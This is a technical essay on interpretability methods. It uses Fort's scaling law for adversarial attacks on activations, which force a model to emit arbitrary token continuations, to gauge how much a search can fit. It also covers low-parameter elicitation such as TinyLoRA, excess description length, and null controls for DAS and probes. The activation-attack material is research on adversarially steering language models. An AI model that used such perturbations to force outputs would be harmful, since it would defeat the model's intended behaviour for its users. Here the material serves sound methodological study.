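To measure how much a search can force, it helps to set a task with no mechanism to find. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, did this by making language models continue random tokens with other random tokens:

1. Draw a random prompt and a random continuation of t tokens.
2. At the first a positions of the prompt, add a trainable vector to the activation just after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into activations.
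3. Train these vectors by gradient descent for up to 300 steps to make the continuation more probable.
4. Count the attempt as a success if the model's most likely output is now the chosen continuation.

Short continuations usually succeed and very long ones fail. Fort fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate against log t and read off t_max, the length at which the rate falls to 50%. He also tried training only a random fraction f of each vector's entries, and training one perturbation to work on n prompts at once, each with its own random continuation. The results followed

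t_max = κfa/n,

where κ is a constant for each model. In Pythia-1.4b, with a and n between 1 and 8 and f as low as 1/8, κ was about 128. Control over a single activation was thus enough to dictate about 128 tokens, and control over eight was enough for about a thousand.

Forcing one token takes d/κ trainable parameters, where d is the width. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, and the last column of the table divides 15.6 by d/κ to give the bits per parameter.

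| Model | Width d | Tokens forced per activation, κ | Numbers per forced token, d/κ | Bits forced per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 | 1.07 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 | 0.64 |
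| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 | 0.33 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 | 0.60 |

Fort explains the law by comparing dimensions. The attack works as long as the dimensions the attacker controls outnumber the dimensions of the output by some factor. In the simplest version, that factor would be one. The attacker would need one number to control each token, because each number has 16 bits of precision and specifying a token takes about 16 bits. In the measurements, the attacker needs 15 to 48 numbers per token.

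Width doesn't fully determine κ. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same width, size and vocabulary, but Phi-1.5 needs only slightly more than half as many numbers per token as Phi-1. Pythia-2.8b is wider than Pythia-1.4b but has a lower κ. An estimate taken from another model could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The 50% criterion is also ambiguous. Fort defines success in the text as producing the whole continuation, but the captions of his success curves refer to the fraction of target tokens predicted correctly. If the curves show that fraction, half of the target tokens are still wrong at t_max.

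Fort set no norm budget. Only the optimizer, Adam, limited the perturbation's norm. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of 0.1 each parameter can change by about 30 over 300 steps. A norm budget would limit how many targets a perturbation can reach. Suppose m targets each need their log odds to rise by s, and their gradients are orthogonal and of length ‖g‖. To first order, the shortest perturbation that reaches all of them has a norm of s√m/‖g‖, so a budget of ε can reach (ε‖g‖/s)² targets. If a norm of 2 is just enough for one target, a norm of 20 is enough for a hundred.

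Projecting a gradient onto a random k-dimensional subspace leaves √(k/d) of its length, which lowers the number of reachable targets to (ε‖g‖/s)²k/d, assuming this number is well below k. The effect on any one target therefore grows as √k while the number of reachable targets grows as k, so Fort's linear law is compatible with the square-root law for a single effect.

### What a perfect training score is worth

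Suppose a researcher trains a steering vector with 2,048 parameters on 100 prompts, each with a one-token answer, and it produces all 100 answers. At 16 parameters per token, the vector can force the model to output about 128 arbitrary tokens. The same training would probably have worked with random answers, so the perfect score is no evidence that the vector uses a real mechanism. Similarly, an alignment map that fits a random network is no evidence that the network implements an algorithm. In Phi-1, which has the same width, the limit would be about 43 tokens, so the ability to force arbitrary tokens would be a less likely explanation for a perfect score.

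This calculation applies the law outside its tested range, because Fort never trained one perturbation on more than eight prompts at once. His prompts were also random strings. He reports that initial experiments with natural text did not suggest a big difference, and that attacks on later layers worked equally well, but he gives no detailed results for either.

At a width of 4,096, the measured rates imply that a vector has a capacity of 85 to 280 arbitrary tokens, which is longer than many responses. Training a vector on a single example stays far below this limit, so success on that example is nearly guaranteed, and only the vector's behavior on other inputs is informative.

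Many interpretability experiments have only two possible answers. A binary label takes one bit, compared with 15.6 for a token drawn from the whole vocabulary, so if bits are the right unit, 2,048 numbers could force about 2,000 arbitrary labels, or roughly one per number. This is an extrapolation, since Fort only tested whole-vocabulary targets. First-order theory gives a similar figure. Each label requires the perturbation δ to satisfy one inequality, gᵢᵀδ > bᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the log odds for prompt i and bᵢ is the shift required for that prompt. If the gradients are linearly independent, a perturbation with d adjustable numbers can satisfy any d such inequalities.

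That condition is weakest in two-answer tasks, where researchers would most like to rely on it. Tanyel and Ayvaz found nearly the same gradient direction for every pair at the readout in these tasks, so a fixed vector moves all the log odds up or down together. It could give similar prompts opposite labels only by exploiting the small differences between their gradients, which would take a very large norm. The practical capacity for binary labels could therefore be much lower than one label per trainable parameter, but nobody seems to have measured it.

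### Releasing an ability with random parameters

Training a small number of parameters can have a large effect when the network can already do the task. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) treats fine-tuning as a problem of limited information and measures how few parameters must be trained to reach a given performance. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across task formats, domains, model sizes and model families, and extended to reasoning models.

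At the rates in the table above, 100 numbers could force a model to output only two to seven arbitrary tokens. Those rates are for activations rather than weights, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between a few tokens and the answers to a large set of questions is too big for this to matter much. If 100 parameters improve performance on a large set of unseen questions, they can't be storing the answers, so most of what produces the improvement must already be in the pretrained model.

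The study presents its counts as upper bounds on the number of parameters required. If 100 random parameters are enough for some level of performance, the minimum is at most 100. A better choice of parameters or a better optimizer might need fewer, so a failure with 100 parameters doesn't show that the ability is missing.

A logistic curve fits the relationship between the parameter count and the share of the gap recovered. Suppose the curve is logistic in log p. The ratio of the recovered share R to the remaining share is then a power of the count:

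R/(1 − R) = (p/p₅₀)^s,

where p₅₀ is the count that recovers half the gap. If 100 parameters recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%, the exponent s is 0.64, and the curve predicts about 19% for ten parameters and 81% for a thousand. Each tenfold increase multiplies the ratio by 4.4, so there is no particular count at which the ability appears.

The fit is useful for interpolation but provides little evidence about why the curve has this shape. The share is by definition zero without training and 100% after full fine-tuning, so any smooth rise between these values looks roughly S-shaped on a logarithmic axis.

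The norm probably changes with the parameter count. If the trainable parameters are 100 weights drawn at random from a model with 7 billion, they would produce only about 1/8,400 of the full first-order effect at a fixed norm. Recovering half the gap with so few therefore takes a much larger change to each weight than full fine-tuning makes. When the norm is left free, a curve of effect against parameter count shows how far a larger norm can make up for having fewer trainable parameters.

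### Mathematics with thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this to an extreme with a method called TinyLoRA. Even at rank one, an ordinary LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trains about 3 million parameters. TinyLoRA replaces each weight matrix W with

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, keeping only the r directions along which W acts most strongly. The main experiments use r = 2. Each Pᵢ is a fixed random r × r matrix. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v_u, which several weight matrices can share. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 adapted matrices, so one number per matrix gives 196 parameters. If about 15 matrices share each number, the total falls to 13 parameters.

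The training method is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and the update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 13 trainable parameters and 95% with 120.

Morris and colleagues also trained on harder problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. The next table gives their average scores as shares of the gap to full fine-tuning.

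| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or 16 | 66% | 29% | – |
| 196 or 252 | 87% | 80% | 29% |
| 392 or 504 | 95% | 88% | 70% |
| 6,272 or 8,064 | 91% | 82% | 70% |
| 100,352 or 129,024 | 96% | 93% | 80% |

The shares are noisy. They dip at several thousand parameters in two models, and one of the six benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 problems. The scores at both ends of the gap also come from an earlier study, so differences in testing may have affected them. Even so, most of the gap closes with a few hundred parameters, fewer than in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. Each TinyLoRA parameter moves several matrices at once along directions that pretraining has made important, so 13 of them are a larger intervention than 13 weights picked at random.

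The size of the adapter gives a strict limit on memorization. Thirteen parameters stored in 16 bits each take up 208 bits, so there are at most 2²⁰⁸ different adapters. A standard result for choosing among a finite number of candidates says that, with 95% probability, none of them has a training accuracy that exceeds its true accuracy by more than

√((b ln 2 + ln 20)/2n),

where b is the number of bits and n is the number of training problems. For 208 bits and the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, this comes to 10 percentage points. For 120 parameters it is 30 points, and beyond about 1,350 parameters it exceeds 100 and guarantees nothing. The bound holds for any training method, but only if the candidates don't depend on the training problems. It would fail if the pretrained model had already seen those problems, and Morris and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen models may have seen similar ones.

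Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and they generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60%, while a Qwen model of the same size scored 74%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models reached 95% of their best performance with fewer trained parameters in absolute terms. The number of trained parameters Fort needed per forced token shows no such trend with model size, which again suggests that forcing and releasing are different processes.

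Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Models with more adapter parameters did earn higher rewards and write longer responses, but Morris and colleagues do not test whether the gains would remain at equal response length.

### Why reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters

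Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with the same number of trainable parameters. It reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Morris and colleagues explain this by the information the adapter has to absorb under each method. Supervised training teaches the model to predict every token of a written solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the solution is correct. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal is the reward. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so the rewards for k answers to a problem carry at most k bits. Features of the answers that are unrelated to the reward vary from sample to sample and tend to cancel out.

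The argument makes the difference plausible, but it can't explain why 13 parameters are enough. With four answers to each of 7,500 problems and three passes through the data, the marks could carry up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times what the adapter can hold. The solution must be compact for some other reason, presumably because the model needs only a small change.

The comparison also changes both the training objective and the source of the training text. The supervised runs used reference solutions that the model hadn't written, while the reinforcement learning runs used the model's own answers. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on the model's own outputs. Running supervised training on those outputs would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of unfamiliar text.

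The untrained model's score also varies within the paper. It is 76% in the comparison that includes the 91% and 83%, but 88.2% in the table of benchmark results, where training 13 parameters on the harder problems raises it to 91.8%. The 13 parameters add 15 points on GSM8K over the first baseline but less than four over the second, and the supervised adapters would score below the second baseline. Differences in prompts or in the required answer format might explain the gap between the baselines. If so, the small adapters may have partly learned how to present an answer.

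### The same method on ten models

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families under the same conditions. Unlike in the 13-parameter adapter above, every matrix shared the same u trainable numbers, with u ranging from 1 to 256. The table shows how many percentage points GRPO added on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, with answers sampled at temperature 1.

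| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| 256 | 16.9 | 21.7 |
| About 81 million (LoRA) | 28.5 | 30.4 |

Four parameters thus gave about a quarter of LoRA's gain, and 256 gave 59% and 71% of it. Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with up to four parameters. On the Instruct models, the gains from these small adapters were indistinguishable from noise. Even LoRA added only 2.9 points to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used for the 13-parameter result, so there was little gain to recover. These results suggest that the original gains depended partly on how the model was tested. They don't directly refute the original result, because Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed at least 3,072.

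The optimizer turned out to matter as much as the count. Besides GRPO, Kulkarni and colleagues tried Bayesian optimization, which needs no gradients. Their version works as follows:

1. Choose values for the u parameters, load the adapter, and measure the share of 256 training problems it solves.
2. Fit a statistical model of how that share depends on the parameters.
3. Use the model to pick the next values to try, within a region that grows after improvements and shrinks after repeated failures.
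4. Repeat for as many rounds as GRPO takes steps.

They also confined the search to the range that GRPO could have reached with its learning rate, so that a longer reach would not explain any advantage. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gains on MATH-500 were:

| Trained parameters | GRPO | Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 10.3 |

For each parameter count, both columns use the same parameters, random matrices and training data. The best achievable result with two parameters should be at least about as good as with one, so the dip to 2.2 under GRPO probably occurs because the search failed to find the best solution. The random matrices differ between counts, which could also contribute. Someone who saw only the GRPO column could easily mistake the dip for a property of the model.

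Bayesian optimization loses its advantage as the number of parameters grows. Averaged over the two Qwen 7B models, it scored 1.6 points below GRPO at 64 parameters, which is within the noise, and 4.7 points below at 256. This fits the earlier comparison of sampling and gradients, in which sampling does well only when the number of dimensions is small.

Sampled accuracy may also overstate the effect of small adapters. A model that samples its tokens makes more mistakes than one that always takes the most likely token, so an adapter could gain points by making the model less random. That would take very few parameters and no new mathematical ability. When the models always took the most likely token, training one to four parameters with GRPO added only 1.1 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH-500, averaged over the four base-model families.

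### Excess description length

The number of trainable parameters indicates how much information training could store in them, but not how much it did store. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of the amount stored, based on data compression. A model that assigns probability q to the correct label can encode that label in −log₂ q bits, which is also its cross-entropy loss on that label.

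Imagine that a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a model and the same training inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender encodes the first label using the model's prediction. The receiver decodes it, both train their copies on that example in the same way, and they move on to the second. The total number of bits sent is the sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it. The excess description length, or EDL, subtracts what the final model would still need for the same number of new examples:

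EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n·L_test(θ*).

Here θᵢ₋₁ are the parameters before example i, ℓ is the loss on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the average loss of the fully trained model on held-out data.

For example, suppose two models are trained to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and end with a test loss of 0.1 bits per label. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 after ten examples, so encoding all the labels during training takes 10 + 99 = 109 bits. The final model would need 100 bits, so the EDL is 9 bits. The second model improves steadily over all 1,000 examples and takes about 550 bits, for an EDL of about 450. The two models can have the same accuracy as each other both before and after training, even though the second had to absorb about 50 times as much information. Training appears to have elicited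 an ability the first model already had, and to have taught the second model a new one.

EDL measures only the generalizable information that training extracts from the data. If the labels are random, a model can memorize them all and still have an expected EDL of zero, because its predictions for new examples don't improve. EDL can even be negative if memorizing makes the model overconfident on new examples. Fort's forced continuations would not count towards EDL, but forcing random tokens does show how much information a set of parameters can hold.

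For a steering vector trained on one example, the sum has a single term, so EDL is the loss on that example before training minus the average loss on held-out examples after training. If the loss on the training example is 60 bits before training and the average held-out loss is 20 bits afterwards, the EDL is 40 bits.

One example can sometimes be enough to identify a rule, because a surprising label eliminates many candidates. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input, and the label is "yes". The label takes 10 bits to encode and identifies the rule. A pretrained model that has already narrowed the right procedure down to a few candidates needs even fewer bits.

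Donoway and colleagues use simplified models to work out what else affects EDL. When a task consists of many separate facts, the information gained per example can rise late, as the examples come close to covering all the facts, and then fall because later examples repeat what the model already knows. If there are 100 concepts and each example covers one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. Learning an answer format instead produces an early burst of information gain, which can look like elicitation, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. A rule that applies to 1% of inputs adds little EDL, however useful it is for those inputs, because the test loss averages over all inputs.

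EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons between tasks have to hold the algorithm fixed. For instance, a high learning rate may lower the final loss but increase the loss on early examples. The definition also assumes a fixed list of labels, so it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, including the training of the 13-parameter adapters.

*Bits That Count* (2026) tests the idea on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example elicit a large part of what the model can do. Controlled experiments that varied what a model knew beforehand link the difference to prior knowledge. These experiments were needed because the shape of a learning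 curve could have other causes, such as the format effect.

### Bits and parameters as units of dose

Dividing EDL by the number of trainable parameters gives the generalizable information learned per parameter, which can be compared with the parameters' capacity. *Bits That Count* estimates this capacity from the trade-off between data and parameter count, and uses it to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

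Fort's measurements allow a crude version of this comparison. His perturbations forced between 0.33 and 1.07 bits per trainable number. At those rates, the 9 bits of the first model in the example above would need about 8 to 27 parameters, and the 450 bits of the second would need roughly 420 to 1,360. An experimenter who trained 100 parameters would see nearly the full effect in the first model and a partial effect in the second. This is only an illustration, because forcing random tokens through activations may be more or less efficient than learning a task through weights.

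Counting in bits makes some very different interventions comparable. Fort also tried replacing tokens in the prompt of Pythia-70m instead of changing activations. Forcing one output token took about eight replaced tokens but only 1/24 of an activation vector, a 200-fold difference per position. Replacing tokens took about 8 bits of control per output bit and changing activations took about 22, which is less than a threefold difference. The second figure assumes that all 16 bits of every number are usable, so the real difference is smaller if the model responds to only some of them.

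The number of bits in storage is not a reliable dose either. When Morris and colleagues compared adapters of equal size in bytes, those with 32-bit parameters did better than those with twice as many 16-bit parameters. One possible reason is rounding during training. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps about eight significant binary digits, so an optimizer step much smaller than 1/256 of a parameter's value is lost to rounding. If so, the extra digits help training find a good adapter more than they help the adapter hold information.

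For any number of trainable parameters, the effect depends on how they act on the network. Morris and colleagues found that, with the same number of trained parameters, using two frozen singular directions instead of one helped modestly, but using more than two made results worse. Sharing a parameter among matrices at a similar depth worked better than sharing it among matrices of the same type. For a given total number of parameters, giving each matrix fewer parameters usually worked better than making more matrices share them.

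Learning rates complicate the comparison further. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and kept the best, so how far the parameters could move may have varied with their number. Kulkarni and colleagues instead made the rate proportional to 1/√u, where u is the number of trainable parameters. With Adam, this keeps the largest possible norm of the trained vector about the same for every u, which comes closer to varying the number of parameters without also varying the norm.

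The relevant quantity is the number of trainable parameters per target the search has to satisfy. By Fort's law, 2,048 parameters can easily force one arbitrary token but can't force a thousand. A steering vector with 4,096 parameters has more than enough to memorize one response. If it were trained on 7,500 different answers, it could force only a few percent of them, and a high score on the rest would need another explanation.

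## Telling overfitting from a real effect with held-out data and null curves

A search that adjusts thousands of parameters can fit a few dozen prompts even if they have nothing useful in common. Held-out prompts show how much of the effect carries over to new inputs. A short calculation shows how the gap between the effect on the training prompts and the effect on held-out prompts depends on the number of prompts, the rank and the norm. A small gap doesn't show that the search found a mechanism; that requires null curves.

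### A toy model of overfitting

This toy model doesn't describe any particular network. Each prompt's gradient is the sum of two parts. The first has length s and is the same for every prompt. The second is noise that differs between prompts, is equally likely to point in any direction, and has a mean squared length of σ². The search fits one perturbation of norm ε to n prompts, and the output responds linearly to that perturbation.

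The perturbation with the largest average effect on the training prompts points along their mean gradient. Averaging n independent noise vectors divides their mean squared length by n, so the mean gradient has a length of about √(s² + σ²/n), and

training effect ≈ ε√(s² + σ²/n).

On a new prompt, the noise is unrelated to the perturbation and contributes nothing on average. Only the shared part counts, and its cosine with the perturbation is s/√(s² + σ²/n). This gives

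held-out effect ≈ εs²/√(s² + σ²/n).

The training effect is therefore 1 + σ²/(ns²) times the held-out effect. The product of the two effects is ε²s², so their geometric mean, εs, estimates the effect of a perturbation along the shared part alone.

Suppose s = 1, σ² = 100, d = 4,096, n = 10 and ε = 1. Each prompt's noise is then ten times as long as the part that all the prompts share. The table compares a search over the whole space with searches in two 64-dimensional subspaces.

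| Space searched | Training effect | Held-out effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 dimensions | 3.32 | 0.30 | 11 |
| 64 dimensions that contain the shared direction | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| 64 random dimensions | 0.41 | 0.04 | 11 |

Either subspace keeps 1/64 of the noise's squared length. If the subspace contains the whole shared direction, the held-out effect triples even though the training effect falls by two thirds. A random subspace also keeps only 1/64 of the shared part's squared length, so both effects fall to an eighth of their original size and their ratio doesn't change. Lowering the rank reduces overfitting only if the subspace contains more of the shared part than a random subspace of the same size.

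To reduce overfitting, the subspace has to come from data other than the training prompts. The ten training gradients span a ten-dimensional subspace that contains their mean, so a search confined to it returns the same perturbation as a search over all 4,096 dimensions, with the same effects of 3.32 on the training prompts and 0.30 on held-out prompts.

More training prompts help regardless of the subspace. In the full space, the ratio falls from 11 with ten prompts to 2 with a hundred and 1.1 with a thousand. The number of test prompts also matters. With 100 of them, the standard error of the held-out effect is about 0.016, so an effect of 0.30 is clearly above zero, but the 0.04 from the random subspace is only about 2.5 standard errors above it.

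The norm doesn't appear in the ratio, but a large norm can hide overfitting when the measure is accuracy. Suppose an answer flips once its log odds have risen by 3. At ε = 1, the perturbation flips nearly all the training prompts and none of the held-out ones. At ε = 30, it flips all the training prompts and about nine in ten of the held-out ones, if the output stays linear that far. The accuracies are now almost equal, but the effect in log odds is still 11 times larger on the training prompts.

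The calculation assumes that the shared part of the gradient is related to the behaviour under study. But optimization can also find an intervention that relies on something all prompts share for another reason, and the effect of that intervention will carry over to new prompts just as well.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) addresses a similar problem in probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from activations. A flexible probe may score well because it has memorized the labels, so Hewitt and Liang also measured accuracy on a control task, where the labels are arbitrary and can only be memorized. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

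In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues adapt this idea to interventions. One of their tasks contrasts "John walked because", which calls for "he", with "Jane walked because", which calls for "she". The control task keeps the sentences but replaces "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give". At each layer and region of the sentence, they subtract the control task's log-odds effect from the real task's. They then take the best region in each layer and average over layers.

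No test sentence appears in the training set, although both sets come from the same templates. The table gives the published averages over 29 tasks for Pythia-1b.

| Method | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Whole-state patching | 4.23 | 4.29 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS scores almost three times as high as the probe but is less selective. Its control effect at the regions where it does best must average at least 10.74 − 3.34 = 7.40, because otherwise its selectivity would exceed 3.34. These figures are all from test sentences, so the arbitrary mapping generalizes to new examples.

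The intervention trained on the control task generalizes because the task keeps the same two classes of input. To first order, swapping along a direction u has an effect of (wᵀu)(uᵀΔ), where Δ is the difference between the activations and w is the gradient of the log odds. Replacing "he" and "she" with "dog" and "give" changes w but not Δ. Training can still find a direction that picks up the real difference between John and Jane and links it to the new words. This link also works on new sentences, because those about men differ from those about women in much the same way. Held-out sentences from the same templates therefore can't reveal that the link is artificial.

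CausalGym's results also nearly provide a null curve for the number of trainable parameters. Every DAS direction has rank one, but the number of parameters trained to find it equals the model's width.

| Model | Width | DAS score | Control effect, at least | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14m | 128 | 3.94 | 2.10 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 7.60 | 4.73 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
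| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | 10.24 | 6.28 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| Pythia-1b | 2,048 | 10.74 | 7.40 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 4,096 | 9.95 | 7.47 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

From the smallest model to Pythia-1b, the DAS score rises by 6.80 but selectivity rises by only 1.50. From Pythia-410m to Pythia-6.9b, the score hardly changes, while selectivity falls by more than a third. These models differ in more than width, so the table can't show how much of the growth in the control effect is due to the number of trainable parameters.

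### Problems with subtracting the control

The probe's selectivity is higher than its score, so its control effect was negative at the regions that set its selectivity. Swapping along the probe's direction made the wrong one of the two arbitrary words more likely. One task shows how this can happen. "What the young man did was" calls for a verb such as "make", while "What the young man ate was" doesn't. Whole-state patching scores 6.04 on this task, but its selectivity is 12.31. "Give" is also a verb, so a change that makes "make" more likely probably makes "give" more likely too. If the control task assigns "give" to the other class of sentences, this counts as a negative control effect, and subtracting it roughly doubles the result.

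The replacement words are therefore not neutral, which exaggerates selectivity on some tasks and could lower it on others. The ranking doesn't depend on this task, though. Without it and its longer version, the probe's average selectivity on Pythia-1b is about 3.9 and DAS's is still 3.3.

Subtraction may also be unfair to DAS. Cross-entropy training raises the probability of the target word, and "dog" presumably starts out much less likely than "he" after "John walked because". The search then has more room to lower the loss on the control task, and may change the model's output more there than on the real task. If so, the control score includes gains that the real score doesn't, and subtracting it removes too much. Replacement words with about the same initial probabilities as the real answers would avoid this.

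The average also hides large differences between tasks. For subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase, DAS scores 5.81, or 4.74 after subtraction. In a task where the inputs differ by a comma ("While the students dressed, the comedian"), it scores 21.13, or 2.85 after subtraction. A single correction for the whole benchmark would be far too large for the first task and too small for the second. The published figures predate Tanyel and Ayvaz's correction of the error in token positions, so scores for individual tasks may change.

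### What each null holds fixed

Arbitrary words are only one way to remove a mechanism. Other nulls keep different parts of the experiment unchanged, and so answer different questions.

| Null | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary answer words | Network, inputs and the two classes | The words the search must produce |
| Shuffled labels | Network, inputs and answer words | Which inputs go with which answer |
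| Random network | Architecture, inputs, labels and search | The learned weights |
| Random subspace of equal rank | Network, inputs, labels and rank | There is no search |
| Wrong algorithm | Network, inputs and search | The variable the search looks for |

Shuffling the labels removes the connection between input and answer, which arbitrary words leave in place. The training effect with shuffled labels therefore measures how much the search can memorize. In a task with two answers, a random label reverses the gradient for about half the prompts, so the part of the gradient that prompts share cancels out on average. In the toy model, searching all 4,096 dimensions gives a training effect of 3.18 with shuffled labels, only 4% less than the 3.32 with true labels. In the 64-dimensional subspace that contains the shared direction, the effect is 0.51 with shuffled labels and 1.08 with true ones.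 The training effect thus distinguishes true labels from shuffled ones better in a well-chosen subspace. On held-out prompts with true labels, a search trained on shuffled labels has an average effect of zero at any rank.

Shuffled labels are therefore a poor null for held-out effects. They would give every DAS direction in CausalGym a baseline near zero, including those trained to produce "dog" and "give". They can show how much of a training score comes from overfitting, but not whether an effect that generalizes is artificial.

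Random subspaces of equal rank show whether an arbitrary change of that rank would have worked. Elazar and colleagues use a similar control in amnesic probing, a 2021 method that deletes the directions from which a linear classifier can predict a property and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Their control deletes the same number of random directions. This comparison is more reasonable for amnesic probing than for DAS, because the classifier is trained without using the deletion's effect on the model's output. The two deletions can still differ in size, since k random directions contain on average k/d of a d-dimensional activation's squared length and the classifier's directions may contain much more. Deleting the classifier's directions could therefore change behaviour more because it changes the activation more.

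A random direction is far too weak a control for a direction trained on the effect. On Pythia-1b, a random direction has an effect of 0.03, while DAS achieves at least 7.40 with arbitrary words, which is about 250 times as large, even though both have rank one.

Another control is to test a wrong hypothesis about the algorithm while leaving the network, the inputs and the search unchanged. Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca whether a price lies between two bounds, and trained Boundless DAS on four hypotheses about how the model might compute the answer. In the next table, the baseline is the approximate accuracy with a random rotation, and the best accuracy is the highest at any layer and token position.

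| Variable in the hypothesis | Baseline | Best accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Is it above the lower bound, and is it below the upper one? | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| The two bounds as a single variable | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

The first two hypotheses gain about three to four times as much as the others. Comparing raw accuracies would understate this difference because the baselines differ: a swap changes the correct answer more often under some hypotheses than under others. The last two gains may not come only from the search, since the model must represent the bounds in some form to answer. If part of those gains reflects that representation, this null is too strict.

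As a control, Wu and colleagues also trained the intervention at the token just before the price. Alpaca processes text from left to right, so its activation there can't contain the result of comparing the price with the bounds. This control changes only the position, and it would suit other experiments where the relevant information appears at a known point in the text.

### Random networks and flexible searches

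A randomly initialised network has learned nothing, so a search that succeeds on it can't have found a learned mechanism. In the random LLaMA-7B model that Wu and colleagues tested, the best subspaces did about as well as always giving the most frequent answer. They raised the probability of "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between the two. This is a large effect, because the random network almost never produced either word without the intervention, but it contains no information about the price. Comparing accuracy before and after the intervention would still include this effect. Measuring the log odds of "yes" over "no" would exclude it.

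An optimized intervention can also change the log odds between two answers in a random network. Arora and colleagues applied DAS to checkpoints of Pythia-1b from different stages of training and found some effect in all of them, including the newly initialised model.

How much a search achieves on a random network depends on how flexible the search is. DAS rotates an activation before swapping some of its coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replace the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations in complicated ways. They prove that if this function is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. The two most important are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output can be produced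 by some activation in each layer.

The activation then identifies the input, so a flexible enough function can compute any variable of the algorithm from the activation and write the value into one coordinate. After a swap changes that coordinate, the inverse function can return an activation that leads to the prescribed output. Constructing such a function requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent can find the function or whether it would work on new examples, so they tested this separately.

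Their first test used the four-object task from the original work on DAS, which compares two pairs, and a network with three layers of 16 units. With a rotation, accuracy on the trained network fell considerably in the third layer, which suggests that the two comparisons are no longer easy to separate there. With a flexible function, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the search no longer showed where the network separates them. In randomly initialised versions of the network, the most flexible functions scored over 80% on test examples, compared with about 50% for guessing. With rotations, Geiger and colleagues had beaten chance only on random networks whose hidden layer was far larger than the input.

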